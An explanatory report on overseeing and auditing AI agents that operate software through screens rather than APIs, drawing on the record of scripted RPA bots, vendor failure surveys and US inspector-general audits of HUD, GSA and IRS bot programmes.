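# Overseeing and auditing AI agents that work through graphical interfaces

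## What is a GUI agent, and why is it harder to oversee than one that uses an API?

A graphical user interface (GUI) is the set of windows, buttons and fields through which a person operates software. A GUI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by reading a screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Vendors often call it a "computer-use agent". Other AI agents work through an API (application programming interface), a defined set of requests through which one program operates another without using its screen. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a calendar. An API agent can create a one-hour meeting with a single request, while a GUI agent has to open the calendar's web page, find the right day, fill in the fields and click to save.

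Organisations have for years used robotic process automation (RPA), which is older than AI agents. Its scripted programs, or bots, carry out fixed steps through the screens people use. These bots broke and cost money to maintain, and auditors found many problems with them. Their record is probably the best guide to what can go wrong when AI agents take over the same screens, as long as we keep in mind how the two differ.

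### The loop

A GUI agent works in a cycle. *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey by Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), expresses one turn of it as *a*ₜ ~ π(*g*, *o*ₜ, *m*ₜ). Here *g* is the user's goal, *o*ₜ is what the agent observes at step *t*, *m*ₜ is its memory of earlier steps, and *a*ₜ is its next action. π is the model's way of choosing an action, and the tilde means that the model samples the action from a range of possible ones. The agent may therefore click on different things in separate runs, even when the goal and screen are the same.

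A GUI agent can observe an interface in three main ways, and a supervisor who looks at the display may not be looking at what the model read. A screenshot is a picture of the display. The accessibility tree is the structured list of on-screen elements that an application exposes to screen readers for blind users. On a web page, the agent can also read the page's code, which the browser holds as a tree of nested elements. Screenshots keep the look of the page but don't show its structure, so the model has to find a button among pixels. The trees are more compact, but Bai and colleagues describe them as often incomplete, noisy or out of step with the display. They can also be very large. In one web agent that the survey covers, the raw page code ran to as much as 800,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Developers therefore filter the tree before the model reads it, and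 one method typically removes more than half of it.

Next the model picks an action and returns it as a request, which a separate program run by the customer carries out. In the sample from *Computer use*, Google's guide for developers, the request is a click at x = 450, y = 120 on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. The customer's program converts these coordinates to a position on the real display and clicks there. The coordinates don't identify what is at that position. Google's newer models attach a short statement of intent, in this case that the click is meant for a search box. This helps a reader of the log, but it is the model's own account of what it was trying to click.

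Then the agent needs to find out what its click did. According to *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the customer's program can answer a click with just the text "OK". This confirms that the program performed the click, but the model needs a new screenshot to tell whether the application accepted it, ignored it or opened an error box. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after every step and evaluate the result. The model can also send several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, in which case it doesn't see the screen until the whole batch has finished.

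The cycle stops when the model stops requesting actions. Until then, in the version OpenAI's *Computer use* describes, the customer's program repeatedly runs the requested actions, captures the updated screen and sends it back. Anthropic's sample code also caps the number of rounds so that a confused agent cannot run up costs indefinitely. In both designs, the model judges whether the task is complete from the same screens it has been reading throughout, because the application it operates does not signal completion.

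### How a bot differs

A robotic process automation (RPA) bot also clicks and types, so it can look like an agent. Wewerka and Reichert (2020), in *Robotic Process Automation*, reviewed 63 publications and found fairly consistent descriptions of bots that handle routine, rule-based work on structured data and leave the underlying applications unchanged. In 2017, the standards body IEEE defined RPA as "a preconfigured software instance that uses business rules and predefined activity choreography", with people managing exceptions.

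A developer writes down every step of a screen-automation bot's task before the bot first runs. For each step, the developer also stores a selector, which describes how to find a button or field, such as by its internal name or position. The bot looks up the selector, acts on whatever matches it and moves to the next step. If the selector uses a field's name and the vendor changes that name, the bot can't look for a substitute because it has no information about the step's purpose. Feng and Chen (2026) make this point in *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?* about earlier screen-automation tools, whose fixed workflows and rigid selectors left them little room to adapt to a changed layout or an ambiguous goal.

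A GUI agent receives a goal and works out the steps as it goes. If a button has moved, the agent can look for it, though whether it does better than a scripted bot in practice is an empirical question. A reviewer can read a bot's script before it runs and object to specific lines. With an agent, the reviewer can read the instructions and test it on sample cases, but can't review its exact path through the screens in advance because the agent chooses its steps during the run.

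Autonomy is a poor way to distinguish GUI agents from scripted automation. Feng and Chen's proposed six-level scale puts the RPA platforms UiPath and Automation Anywhere at Level 3, alongside two agents that run on language models. The scale measures how much the software does unaided, and a long script can do a lot unaided. For an auditor, it matters more whether someone set the steps in advance.

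### One task, two routes

A hypothetical small company keeps its books in an old accounting program with no API. One of its suppliers, Hallam Timber, has changed banks, and the company wants an agent to enter the new bank details and then pay one invoice, number 2087, for £1,840. This kind of work is ordinary, and one case in Wewerka and Reichert's review concerns bots that did nearly the same job, processing changes in employees' payment details.

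Suppose first that the program did have an API. The whole task would be two requests, along these lines:

```
update_supplier_bank_details(
    supplier = "Hallam Timber",
    sort_code = "00-12-34",
    account_number = "00314417")

pay_invoice(
    invoice = "2087",
    amount = 1840.00,
    from_account = "Main current account")
```

Through the screen, the same task looks like this:

1. Click the Suppliers menu.
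2. Click the search box.
3. Type "Hallam".
4. Double-click Hallam Timber, which sits one row above Hallam Tiling.
5. Click the Bank tab.
6. Click Edit.
7. Triple-click the old sort code to select it.
8. Type the new sort code.
9. Triple-click the old account number.
10. Type the new account number.
11. Click Save.
12. Click Yes in the box that asks whether to overwrite the record.
13. Click the Purchases menu.
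14. Click Unpaid Invoices.
15. Click the search box.
16. Type "2087".
17. Tick the invoice.
18. Click Pay.
19. Select the main current account.
20. Click Post.
21. Click OK on the message that follows.

Of these twenty-one actions, only the Yes at step 12 and the Post at step 20 change the company's records. The others find things, fill in a form or dismiss a message. A list of clicks shows these two like any other click, as a pair of coordinates and a time. The sum of £1,840 doesn't appear in the agent's actions either, because the program fills it in from the invoice. If the agent clicks one row off at step 4, Hallam Timber's new details go into Hallam Tiling's record, and every later click on that record still lands where it should.

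More steps also mean more chances to go wrong, and Zhang and colleagues note that errors can compound over a GUI agent's sequence of decisions. If each of twenty-one actions independently had a 99% chance of being right, the whole sequence would have about an 81% chance. This calculation is only an illustration, because real agents can notice a mistake and go back. But a supervisor then has to watch for both the mistakes and the attempted repairs.

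### What the API version supplies

The two requests carry with them most of what a supervisor would want, and commercial products show each part.

When an agent uses an API, the operation it requests has a name. For example, Salesforce's *Apply Payment Action*, a reference page for the company's business software, describes a request whose address ends in "applyPayment". A control program can identify the action from this address before the agent carries it out.

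An API request also lists its parameters separately. Xero, which makes online accounting software, publishes connector code (mirrored on Glama) in which a payment request takes an invoice, an account and an amount, with an optional date and reference. A company that wants a second person to approve every payment above £1,000 can enforce the rule by comparing the amount with the limit. If the agent works through the screen instead, a control program would have to recognise from an image that the agent's next click will land on the Post button and that the amount shown elsewhere in the window exceeds the limit.

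API permissions can be narrow. Salesforce requires a specific user permission, assigned by an administrator, for its payment resources. Xero's *Granular Scopes* explains that apps created since 2 March 2026 request only the permissions they need, while older apps have until September 2027 to switch. Documentation from CData, which sells connectors to such systems, lists separate Xero permissions for invoices, payments and contacts. If an app requests something outside its permissions, Xero refuses the request and returns an error with the reason.

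Finally, an API call returns a result from the application. The sample reply in *Apply a payment*, from the billing software vendor Zuora, gives the payment's number and amount, who created and last updated it, and when each happened. The application produces this reply from its own data, whereas a GUI agent gets a picture of a window that may or may not contain the word "Posted".

An API doesn't guarantee any of this, as the first half of the supplier task shows. Databuzz's *Can I set the Contact Batch Payment Details?*, an undated support page from a firm that connects other software to Xero, reports that only users with a special bank-account permission can see and edit a contact's bank details in Xero's web interface, and that the API had no equally specific permission. When that page was written, the web interface restricted access to the most sensitive field in the task more tightly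 than the API did. An API also doesn't check the purpose of a request, so a correctly formed one can still pay the wrong invoice.

A GUI agent can normally reach whatever its login can reach. An administrator can narrow that access by giving the login a restricted role, if the old program has roles. Controls outside the program tend to be coarser. One example is the preview version of the screen-operating tool in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Computer use*, the agent could operate any website or application by default, though a customer could limit it to an approved list of sites and applications. Approving the accounting program so that the agent could open the Bank tab would also let it open every other tab its account can use. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that a GUI agent may accidentally reach privileged or destructive functions,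 because the interface is designed for people and it is hard to impose a detailed security policy on mouse movements.

### Oversight and auditability

Oversight is the ability to watch an agent at work, stop it and correct what it does. Auditability is the ability to establish afterwards what happened and who was responsible. A system can have either without the other. If a clerk sits beside the machine and follows all twenty-one actions but nobody keeps a record, there is oversight but no way to answer a question about the payment in March. A job that runs unattended at night with complete records is auditable but has no oversight.

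Zhang and colleagues rate GUI agents as more transparent than API agents because a user can see each click, while API calls run out of sight. That advantage depends on someone watching. But in its preview documentation, Microsoft recommends the tool chiefly for autonomous agents that work in the background without user interaction.

The agent is easy to stop, because the customer's program carries out each click and can halt before the next one, but the unfinished work is harder to sort out than with an API. When the job takes two API requests, a halt can leave it half done at only one point, after the bank details have been changed and before the invoice has been paid. On the screen there are twenty such points. At one of them, a form contains the new sort code and the old account number, unsaved, in a window that the next user of the machine may find open. Whoever steps in has to work out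 which of these states the job is in before correcting anything.

The difference is even greater for an auditor. A stored API request contains the operation, the parameters and the caller, and the reply is stored with it. After a screen session, someone has to match the agent's action log, made up of coordinates and screenshots, with whatever log the accounting program keeps of changes to its data. The program's log may identify only the logged-in account, which could belong to the agent or to the clerk who started it. Feng and Chen call for clear permission boundaries, transparent action logs and agents that are "auditable by design", but they do not specify what such a log would have to contain.

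### Why organisations use the screen anyway

People use GUI agents mainly because much software can't be automated any other way. An API agent can do only what a developer has chosen to expose, and Zhang and colleagues observe that mobile developers in particular often restrict outside access to keep control of their ecosystems. Old business software frequently has no API at all. Building one takes the IT department's time, and one of the publications in Wewerka and Reichert's review recommends robotic process automation (RPA) for processes that the department does not treat as a priority. A GUI agent can use the screens that already exist. As Microsoft puts it, "If a person can use an app or website, computer use can too."

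Vendors now sell GUI agents for work that APIs don't cover. On 1 October 2026 GitHub (2026) released computer use in public preview for Copilot, its AI assistant for programmers, on macOS and Windows. Copilot can read an application's accessible content and visual context, click controls, enter and edit text, scroll, drag and move between applications. GitHub lists legacy and GUI-only software without an API among the intended targets, and its demonstration shows Copilot working through an expense report in a web browser. OpenAI's *Computer Use* similarly recommends having Codex, the company's coding agent, use the screen for tasks where command-line tools or structured integrations fall short.

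Microsoft announced on 13 May 2026 that computer-using agents in Copilot Studio had left preview (Mustapha Lazrek, 2026, *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available*). Its showcase customer is Graebel, a company that manages employee relocations and receives thousands of requests a year, mostly as unstructured emails. Graebel's in-house platform, Global Connect, lacked API support. The agent now reads the emails, checks each request against business rules, enters the order through Global Connect's screens and passes exceptions to people. Microsoft reports less manual effort and faster turnaround but gives no figures. It adds that Graebel's earlier attempts to automate the work "proved too rigid" for the variety of requests.

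## How often did RPA bots fail, and what did they cost to keep running?

Nobody has published a reliable failure rate for RPA bots. Most figures come from companies that sell bots or products meant to replace them, and the most detailed academic figures cover only twelve processes. The evidence on value is better because inspectors at three US agencies checked official claims about savings. They found that the savings either fell well short of the agency's figure or had too little evidence behind them, and that the agencies had kept poor records of what the bots cost.

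### How a bot breaks

Suppose the small company with the old accounting program had bought a bot to update its suppliers' bank details. The bot's selector for the sort code field relies on the field's internal name, "SortCode". If the accounting program's vendor renames the field "BankSortCode", a clerk sees no difference on the screen, but the bot can no longer find the field.

Some selectors use a position instead of a name. If the update moves the Save button to the right and puts Delete in its old place, a bot that clicks fixed coordinates will click Delete. An unexpected dialog box, such as a password-expiry warning, can appear over the form and receive the bot's keystrokes. On a slow page, the bot may type the account number before its field appears, so the number goes nowhere or into whichever field had the cursor.

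Scripts that test software through its screens work in much the same way as RPA bots, and *Adaptive Automation* (2015) describes how these scripts break. They fail when developers rename an element, change its type or move it into a different container. Even cosmetic changes can break them, such as rounding a button's corners, rewording a link or shifting a button by one pixel. One missed action can also make later steps fail. Someone then has to investigate the failure, update the script and repeat a sequence of tests to check the fix. A bot's owner faces similar work whenever a vendor changes a screen.

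Many failures are unrelated to the layout. *A systematic literature review on Robotic Process Automation security* (2022) mentions failed logins, missing directories and full disks, any of which can halt a bot, as well as inaccurate data. It recommends that developers treat application exceptions differently from business exceptions. An application exception is a technical fault, such as a program timing out. A business exception is a case the rules can't handle, such as an invoice with no supplier number. If an item in a queue raises a business exception, the bot should log it and go on to the next item.

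KAS Bank, a Dutch bank that provides custody and fund administration, ran 20 financial processes on five RPA bots. Oshri and Plugge (2021), in *What Do You See in Your Bot?*, interviewed 15 people there and found that most exceptions came from incomplete or incorrect data, such as letters in a field meant for numbers. The bot listed these cases in an exception report, and staff corrected them by hand. In a proof of concept, the bot flagged 20% of all transactions. The bank wanted it to handle 2,000 transactions a week, so at that rate staff would have had to correct about 400 a week.

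### Bots that stop and bots that carry on

For oversight, KAS Bank's exceptions were a fairly good kind of failure, because the bot detected that it couldn't process a case and passed it to a person. A bot that stops altogether causes delays and perhaps a backlog, but somebody should eventually notice that the work isn't getting done. It is much worse if the bot carries on and writes wrong data, because its own record may show only completed cases.

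Which of these happens can depend on what the selector finds. The bot raises an error if the selector matches nothing, but it may not if the selector matches the wrong thing. Suppose the accounting bot finds Hallam Timber by opening the first row of the search results. This works until the company adds another supplier called Hallam, which takes over that row. The bot then opens the new supplier's record, enters Hallam Timber's account number, clicks Save and reports success.

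*UFO2* (2025), a paper promoting an AI agent as an alternative to RPA, warns that reordered buttons and relabelled menus can "silently break" RPA scripts, but it doesn't say how often this happens.

Bots can fail even when the screen stays the same. In an editorial also called *Robotic Process Automation*, van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl (2018) warned that bots may start making incorrect decisions when the context changes, and that people may not notice for some time. For example, if a tax rate changes and the script still contains the old one, the bot will still find every screen element it needs but will enter the wrong tax on every invoice.

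There is very little evidence on how common such errors are. *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), by the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), describes one case in a footnote. A bot in regular use reportedly gave inaccurate results, and its user said the office might go back to doing the work by hand. The inspectors learned of this only because the user had noticed. Surveys have the same limitation, since respondents can report only the failures they know about.

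### The vendors' surveys

Pega (2019), in *Survey: Most Businesses Find RPA Effective But Hard To Deploy and Maintain*, polled 509 decision makers at companies with revenues of at least $100 million, all of which used RPA or a desktop version of it. Of these, 87% had experienced bot failures, with 44% calling the breakage small, 37% moderate and 6% quite large. Also, 41% said managing the bots was taking more time and resources than they had expected. These figures are respondents' impressions, and Pega gave no count of failed runs.

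On a later page about the same survey, Pega wrote that 87% of respondents had "substantial problems with broken bots". This contradicts its original press release, in which half of that group described the breakage as small. The exaggeration suited Pega's sales pitch. Pega sells bots but presents them as a short-term measure (its chief technology officer called them "band-aids" in the press release) and recommends its broader process-automation software for the long run.

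The survey is also weak evidence of how long bots last. Respondents expected their bots to last about three years, but their programmes were on average only 1.8 years old.

Robocorp (2022), an RPA company, reported worse results from an online survey of users in IT teams. Bots broke at least once a week for 69% of respondents, and for 84% of those in finance. Forty-one percent of respondents said a broken bot took more than five hours to fix. The same announcement promoted Robocorp's "Gen2" product, which the company said would make bots less fragile.

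Robocorp's announcement doesn't give the number of respondents or how many bots they ran. Without the number of bots, the weekly figure is hard to interpret. A company whose only bot breaks every week would give the same answer as a company with 300 bots, one of which breaks every week, even though the second company's bots are far more reliable overall. The survey is decent evidence that bots needed regular attention, but it can't be used to estimate how likely any one bot was to fail.

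### The claim that 30 to 50% of projects fail

The widely repeated claim that 30 to 50% of RPA projects fail goes back to *Get ready for robots* (2016), a short paper by the consultancy EY. EY wrote that it had "seen as many as 30 to 50%" of initial RPA projects fail, but it didn't say how many projects it had seen or how it defined failure. It also said that companies often called it in after a first attempt had failed, so it probably saw a higher failure rate than is typical.

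EY, which was selling help with RPA, said the technology was not to blame. The ten common issues it lists are mostly about planning and organisation, such as choosing an unsuitable process or having no business case. In one, the bot takes over part of an employee's work and the employee takes up other tasks, so the company does not make the planned savings. Such a project could count as a failure even if the bot worked perfectly.

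The claim became firmer as people repeated it. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) attributed what had been the firm's impression to "an EY study" and dropped the words "as many as". In *Why Some RPA Deployments Fail. And What You Can Do About It*, UiPath, a large RPA vendor, cited a "recent report" and wrote that 30 to 50% of projects "initially fail". EY had been writing about companies' initial projects, whereas UiPath's wording suggests that the projects recover. Neither version can be used as a failure rate for bots.

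### Success rates for twelve processes

*Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (Průcha, 2023) used processing times from twelve automated processes, ten in banking and two in human resources, and reported the percentage of cases that the bot processed successfully in each. The success rate was above 90% in seven processes and 82%, 69%, 57%, 19% and 5% in the other five.

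Each process had between about 90 and 1,650 cases. Across all cases, the bots succeeded about 74% of the time, but the median process had a success rate of 92%. Most of the difference comes from one banking process that failed in 95% of its 1,000 cases.

Průcha picked the processes by hand, so neither figure is an estimate for bots in general. Two were examples of automation that worked well, and had been running for more than two years and optimised several times. The rest were problem processes that had only recently gone live and were still receiving close support after launch. This sample probably makes bots look worse than they usually are.

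The spread between processes is more useful. The best process succeeded in every case and the worst in one case out of twenty, although both were in banking and ran on the same RPA platform. An organisation therefore needs a success rate for each process, since an average could hide a bot that hardly works. Even with a 94% success rate, the largest process left about 100 of its 1,650 cases for people to sort out.

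Průcha's main aim was to find out whether a manager could spot a troubled bot from its timing. For each process, the study calculated several measures of how much the duration of a case varied. The one that tracked success best was the coefficient of mean deviation:

CMD = (1/*n*) × Σ|*x*ᵢ − μ| / μ

Here *x*ᵢ is the time that case *i* took, μ is the mean time and *n* is the number of cases. A value of 0.1 means that cases differed from the mean by 10% on average. The value was 0.06 for one process with a 99% success rate and 0.9 for the process with a 5% success rate. Across all twelve processes, the correlation between this measure and the success rate was −0.91, so bots with more erratic timing tended to fail more often.

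The sample was only twelve hand-picked processes, and the relationship may be weaker elsewhere. But the method is easy to apply because it needs only the duration of each case. It would be less useful for detecting silent errors, because a bot can enter the wrong account number at a steady pace, and its cases may even count as successes.

### What inspectors found when they checked the savings

In March 2022, HUD's technology office reported that its 14 production bots were saving 13,644 labour hours a year. The HUD Office of Inspector General asked the offices that were supposed to be using them and found only seven distinct bots in use, saving about 1,015 hours a year, or roughly half of one employee's working time. Of the remaining seven, offices had abandoned two without ever using them, and three were reportedly finished but idle. HUD had effectively double-counted the other two, because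 each ran as part of a single process with another bot.

Two thirds of the claimed saving came from one bot, which was supposed to save 9,100 hours a year by summarising reports for financial audits. HUD took about three years to develop it, and by then staff had already processed the transactions by hand. The technology office had no process for measuring savings and relied on early estimates from the offices that wanted the bots.

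HUD spent at least $489,885 on contractors for a bot to email employees who were late with their security training. The bot took more than 18 months to build, and HUD expected it to save 100 hours a year but had not put it into use. The inspectors thought the department's existing spreadsheet and email programs could probably have done the job. Another bot, which reassigned employees' roles in an IT system, cost at least $408,238 and saved 316 hours a year. Over five years, that would be about $250 per hour saved.

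HUD's technology office also didn't know that at least two bots were not operational, or that a third was doing real work in an environment meant only for development and testing. The RPA system could keep central logs but wasn't storing them, and neither officials nor the contractor who administered the system knew this.

The same inspectors cited the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages property and purchasing for the US government, as an example of what bots could achieve. The GSA had reportedly built more than 100 bots that saved an estimated 430,000 hours a year, though the inspectors said in a footnote that they had not verified the figure.

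In November 2023, GSA's inspector general reported that the agency lacked evidence to support the savings it claimed from its bots. In its financial report for 2020, GSA had said that more than 70 bots saved it over 240,000 work hours every year. Its programme manager, James Gregory, gave an average of about 3,400 hours per automation in GovernmentCIO Media & Research's *GSA's RPA Success Story Provides a Template for Widespread Agency Adoption*, which is the work of more than one and a half full-time employees for each bot.

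The auditors recommended that GSA evaluate its bots' performance, develop auditable measures of the hours saved and track what each bot cost to develop. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (June 2026) concluded, after limited testing, that the agency had taken appropriate corrective action. The review gives no new figure for savings, so it doesn't support the original figure of 240,000 hours saved.

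The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) did better with a bot that collects information from several external websites to check whether a contractor is eligible for a government contract. The IRS expected it to save 11,250 hours a year. *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that the bot saved about 2,740 hours in its first year, worth $328,800. TIGTA matched records of the bot's use to 1,096 contracts and multiplied by 2.5 hours, the IRS's own estimate of the time saved on each. TIGTA did not independently check whether the bot was as accurate as the manual process.

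The shortfall arose mainly because IRS managers hadn't required their staff to use the bot, not because it broke. The managers wanted people to accept it voluntarily and were worried about morale. Staff may have done the work by hand for as many as 1,618 other contracts.

### The cost of keeping bots running

In its first year, the IRS bot saved a little less than the $376,450 the agency had paid a contractor to help develop and deploy it. On those numbers, it would pay for itself early in its second year. But the IRS had not charged any of its other costs, such as staff time and software licences, to the bot. TIGTA concluded that no one could determine the true cost of the agency's RPA projects without more detailed records.

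The agency's overall accounts don't show the cost of upkeep either. The IRS spent about $5.1 million on its RPA programme in the 2019 fiscal year, but $1.5 million of that went on a category that combined contract support, platform support, development and operations, so an outsider can't separate the cost of building new bots from the cost of maintaining old ones. HUD couldn't have calculated its upkeep costs because it didn't track total costs for individual bots or for its programme.

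Průcha writes that organisations very often spend more time maintaining bots than automating further processes. Průcha cites earlier research, including a case study of Nordea Bank, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible for organisations with many bots, since each new bot adds maintenance work and leaves fewer processes worth automating.

Several of HUD's bots saved only 24 to 26 hours a year. If each repair took five hours, the threshold in Robocorp's survey, about five repairs a year would cancel the benefit. We don't know how often those bots broke, but HUD discontinued funding for its main RPA contract in March 2022, and its own staff lacked the capacity to maintain the bots properly if they stopped working.

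### What bots did well

Most organisations that answered surveys were happy with their bots. In Pega's survey, 67% said robotic automation was more effective than they had expected and 8% said it was less effective. This result is in one respect more credible than the survey's bad news, because Pega had a reason to emphasise the problems.

Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?* (2017) reported that bots paid for themselves in less than 12 months. Among users, 92% said RPA met or exceeded their expectations for compliance, 90% for accuracy, 86% for productivity and only 59% for cost reduction. Deloitte sells RPA consulting and relied on users' own reports, so I'd treat the figures with caution. But the ranking fits the government audits, in which the weakest claims were about savings.

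It makes sense that bots would be accurate, since a bot that copies a figure from one field to another applies the same rules every time and doesn't skip lines. One of the processes in Průcha's study succeeded in all of its roughly 400 cases. Bots could also be introduced quickly when the process was simple. KAS Bank automated its first two processes within six weeks.

### Forgetting how to do the work

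Companies also leave some RPA costs out of their budgets. In *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues (2024) interviewed professionals about the drawbacks of using bots in accounting. Interviewees complained that companies used RPA as a quick fix instead of repairing faults in their core systems. They also described serious control and security problems, complicated governance, and costs that organisations misunderstood and understated. The neglected costs included maintenance and security, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*.

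The interviewees' remaining concern was the loss of process knowledge, since employees may forget how to do a job once a bot does it every day. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but it matters for oversight because people have to take over the cases a bot can't handle. They also need to know what a correct result looks like to notice a wrong one.

Such gaps can predate the bots. Oshri and Plugge found that employees at KAS Bank understood only their own steps even before automation, and the development team struggled to piece together the whole process from what they told it. Employees had previously known whom to contact when a handover went wrong, but once bots did much of the work, they became unsure who was responsible for what. They also needed to understand more of the process than before, because the cases that reached them were the ones the bots had failed to complete.

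## What did auditors find when they examined how bots were controlled?

An internal control is a procedure that prevents or detects error and fraud, such as requiring a second person to approve a payment. Auditors check whether a control would work if people followed it, and whether people do follow it. At the US General Services Administration (GSA), the written controls for bots looked fairly thorough, but staff had never carried out some of the most important ones.

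The evidence comes from GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), a report by the agency's Office of Inspector General (OIG) on an audit that ran from October 2022 to March 2024. GSA had plenty of experience with robotic process automation (RPA). In December 2022 it had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones, and in 2019 it had set up a network, the Federal RPA Community of Practice, to help other federal agencies adopt bots. The network's guide for executives, *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), warned that RPA could create compliance and control risks.

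### Three checks that nobody carried out

GSA's bot policy required baseline monitoring, which should alert managers if a bot accesses, reads, writes or moves more data than it is supposed to, but GSA never developed the ability to do this. For example, if a bot that usually updates five suppliers' bank records a day changed 400 one morning, baseline monitoring should alert managers.

The policy also required bot custodians, the employees who run the bots, to review the activity logs every week for logic and processing errors. Managers told the auditors that custodians had never had access to the logs. The March 2020 version stayed in force until February 2023, so for almost three years GSA required a weekly review that custodians could not perform.

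GSA had to review each bot's security controls and activities once a year and decide whether to approve it for continued use, but GSA did not complete these reviews. A bot could therefore keep running under its original approval even if its work had changed.

The auditors do not report any case of a bot damaging records. But GSA was doing none of the three checks its own policy relied on to find bots silently entering wrong data.

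### GSA deleted the requirements

Managers told the auditors that many of the security requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. In February 2023, four months after the audit began, GSA published a revised policy without the three checks. Its chief information security officer approved the revision. GSA's *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2023) states in its change record that staff clarified the documentation requirements "to align to current practices".

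On these three points, the revision brought GSA into compliance with its own policy without improving how it monitored the bots, so anyone who compared the new policy with GSA's practice would have found nothing missing.

A rule that nobody follows gives managers and auditors false assurance, which is a reason to delete it. The weekly reviews would also have taken time. One review a week for each of 119 bots comes to about 6,200 a year. At 15 minutes each, they would take roughly 1,550 hours, or three quarters of one employee's working year. That is a lot for a small team, but not for a programme that claimed to save 240,000 hours a year. GSA could instead have given custodians access to the logs and asked them to review a sample.

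GSA OIG objected mainly to how GSA made the changes. The auditors believed managers had weakened controls in reaction to the audit, without comprehensively assessing what the programme needed.

### Security plans that left out the bots

A system security plan describes how an organisation protects one of its IT systems. At GSA, each plan had to cover all data flows into and out of the system, and the bot policy required it to list the bots that used the system. The auditors found that staff had not updated any of the plans for 16 systems as the policy required. Seven plans did not mention bots, and ten failed to list and authorise the bot accounts, which are logins that GSA issues to software instead of people.

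Someone who relied on one of those seven plans to protect a payments system would not have known that software was logging in and changing records, so they would have had no reason to ask how fast it could change them or who could alter its script.

According to the change record in GSA's guide, the agency added this requirement in November 2019 and dropped it for "simple" bots in March 2020. The 2023 revision changed the rest of the requirement to "Suggested Actions". The auditors' figures do not separate simple bots from complex ones, so some of the missing entries may have been for bots that were already exempt. But GSA's general security policy still required the plans to document every data flow, so the exemption would not excuse a plan that left bots out altogether.

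The officials responsible for the RPA systems' security said that getting the plans updated was beyond the programme's responsibilities, resources and authority. The plans belonged to the staff of each system, who did not necessarily know which bots were using it, although the RPA programme did. The chief information security officer and one of those officials later agreed that the programme should track whether staff had updated the plans.

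### Access that outlasted the bots

After a bot is retired, the people who ran it may still have access to the systems it used. GSA had assigned 56 custodians to its 24 retired bots. The auditors found that GSA had failed to remove access within 14 days for 55 of them, and eight still had access at the time of the audit. Two custodians of a bot that handled Social Security numbers kept their access for more than four months after it was retired. Seven custodians of another bot with similar data kept theirs for almost ten months.

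Thirteen developers had built the retired bots. According to the programme's director, GSA had not removed any developer's access to those bots or to the associated systems and data. The director said nobody had considered how to retire bots when they set up the programme.

GSA replied that its policy set 14 days only for notifying account managers that someone no longer needed an account. The policy as the auditors describe it seems to support this, but ten months is a long delay on either reading. GSA also said that it reduced the risk by promptly disabling retired bots. But disabling a bot does not stop its former custodian from logging in to the system it used, and the auditors answered that many custodians and developers had kept access to the systems and data as well as to the bots.

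In June 2023 managers introduced a process for removing custodians' access within 30 days, but they did not add it to the written policy or extend it to developers. Managers had also been requesting removals through informal channels, and for three custodians they could not produce any record of the removal. GSA may have removed their access on time, but auditors could not confirm this without a record.

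### How far the findings reach

The access figures cover all 24 retired bots, so they do not depend on a sample. For the security plans, the auditors chose 20 of the 119 active bots by judgement, not at random. Those 20 bots used 16 of the 21 systems that bots interacted with, and the auditors cautioned that the results could not be projected to all 21. Even if the plans for the other five systems met the policy, about three quarters of the 21 systems had plans that did not.

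The audit covers only one agency, and a better-managed one might have done better. But inspectors at HUD found a similar problem in that department, which was not storing central logs.

GSA accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. The auditors had warned that a bot could delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed. GSA said its controls made it "technically impossible" for a bot to delete that many by mistake before the agency noticed. The auditors answered that their warning was background based on the Community of Practice's guide, not something they had found at GSA. Their answer did not settle whether GSA's other controls would have stopped such a bot.

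GSA also said that its bots could not delete or overwrite data "unless specifically programmed to do so". This is somewhat reassuring for a scripted bot because a reviewer can search the script for deletions, although the bot could still delete data by accident if a button moved. The same statement would not be reassuring for an AI agent, because nobody programs its individual steps.

GSA defended deleting the requirements, maintaining that its policy updates had kept the bots secure. The auditors replied that GSA had removed requirements as the audit team was pointing out that the agency wasn't meeting them. GSA did promise to require updates to the bots' security plans again.

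### What GSA has still to do

GSA OIG's online entry for the audit still lists four of the seven recommendations as open. GSA has not finished assessing whether its monitoring controls work, created a way to enforce its bot policy, checked every affected security plan for bot access, or checked whether the controls in those plans need updating. According to GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026), the agency moved the deadline for all four from 31 July 2025 to 31 August 2026, which has also passed. None of the ten reports GSA OIG issued between 27 August and 10 November 2026 is a follow-up on bot security.

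Under the three recommendations no longer on the list, GSA was to require plan updates when it approves a bot, set up procedures for considering changes to security controls, and develop a process for removing access. It could do this largely by writing rules and procedures. The four recommendations still open more than two years after the audit require GSA to find out whether controls work and to go through the existing plans one by one. Completing them would show whether GSA's rules have any effect, though they may still be open only because this work takes longer.

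GSA's problems with controls extend beyond bots. In its *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), the GSA Office of Inspector General wrote that since 2018 it had cited the agency for lacking effective controls or not following the ones it had. But in June 2026 the office concluded that GSA had taken appropriate action on the separate savings audit.

### The COSO framework

Many companies organise their internal controls around a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which is sponsored by five US-based accounting, finance and auditing associations. COSO commissioned *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024), which applies the framework to bots and sets out 14 control requirements in four areas.

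| Area | Control requirements |
|---|---|
| Deciding to use a bot | Check whether existing software can automate the process. Check whether an existing bot can do it. Make sure bots comply with IT rules. Make sure developers are competent and follow policy. Identify the bots that affect internal controls. |
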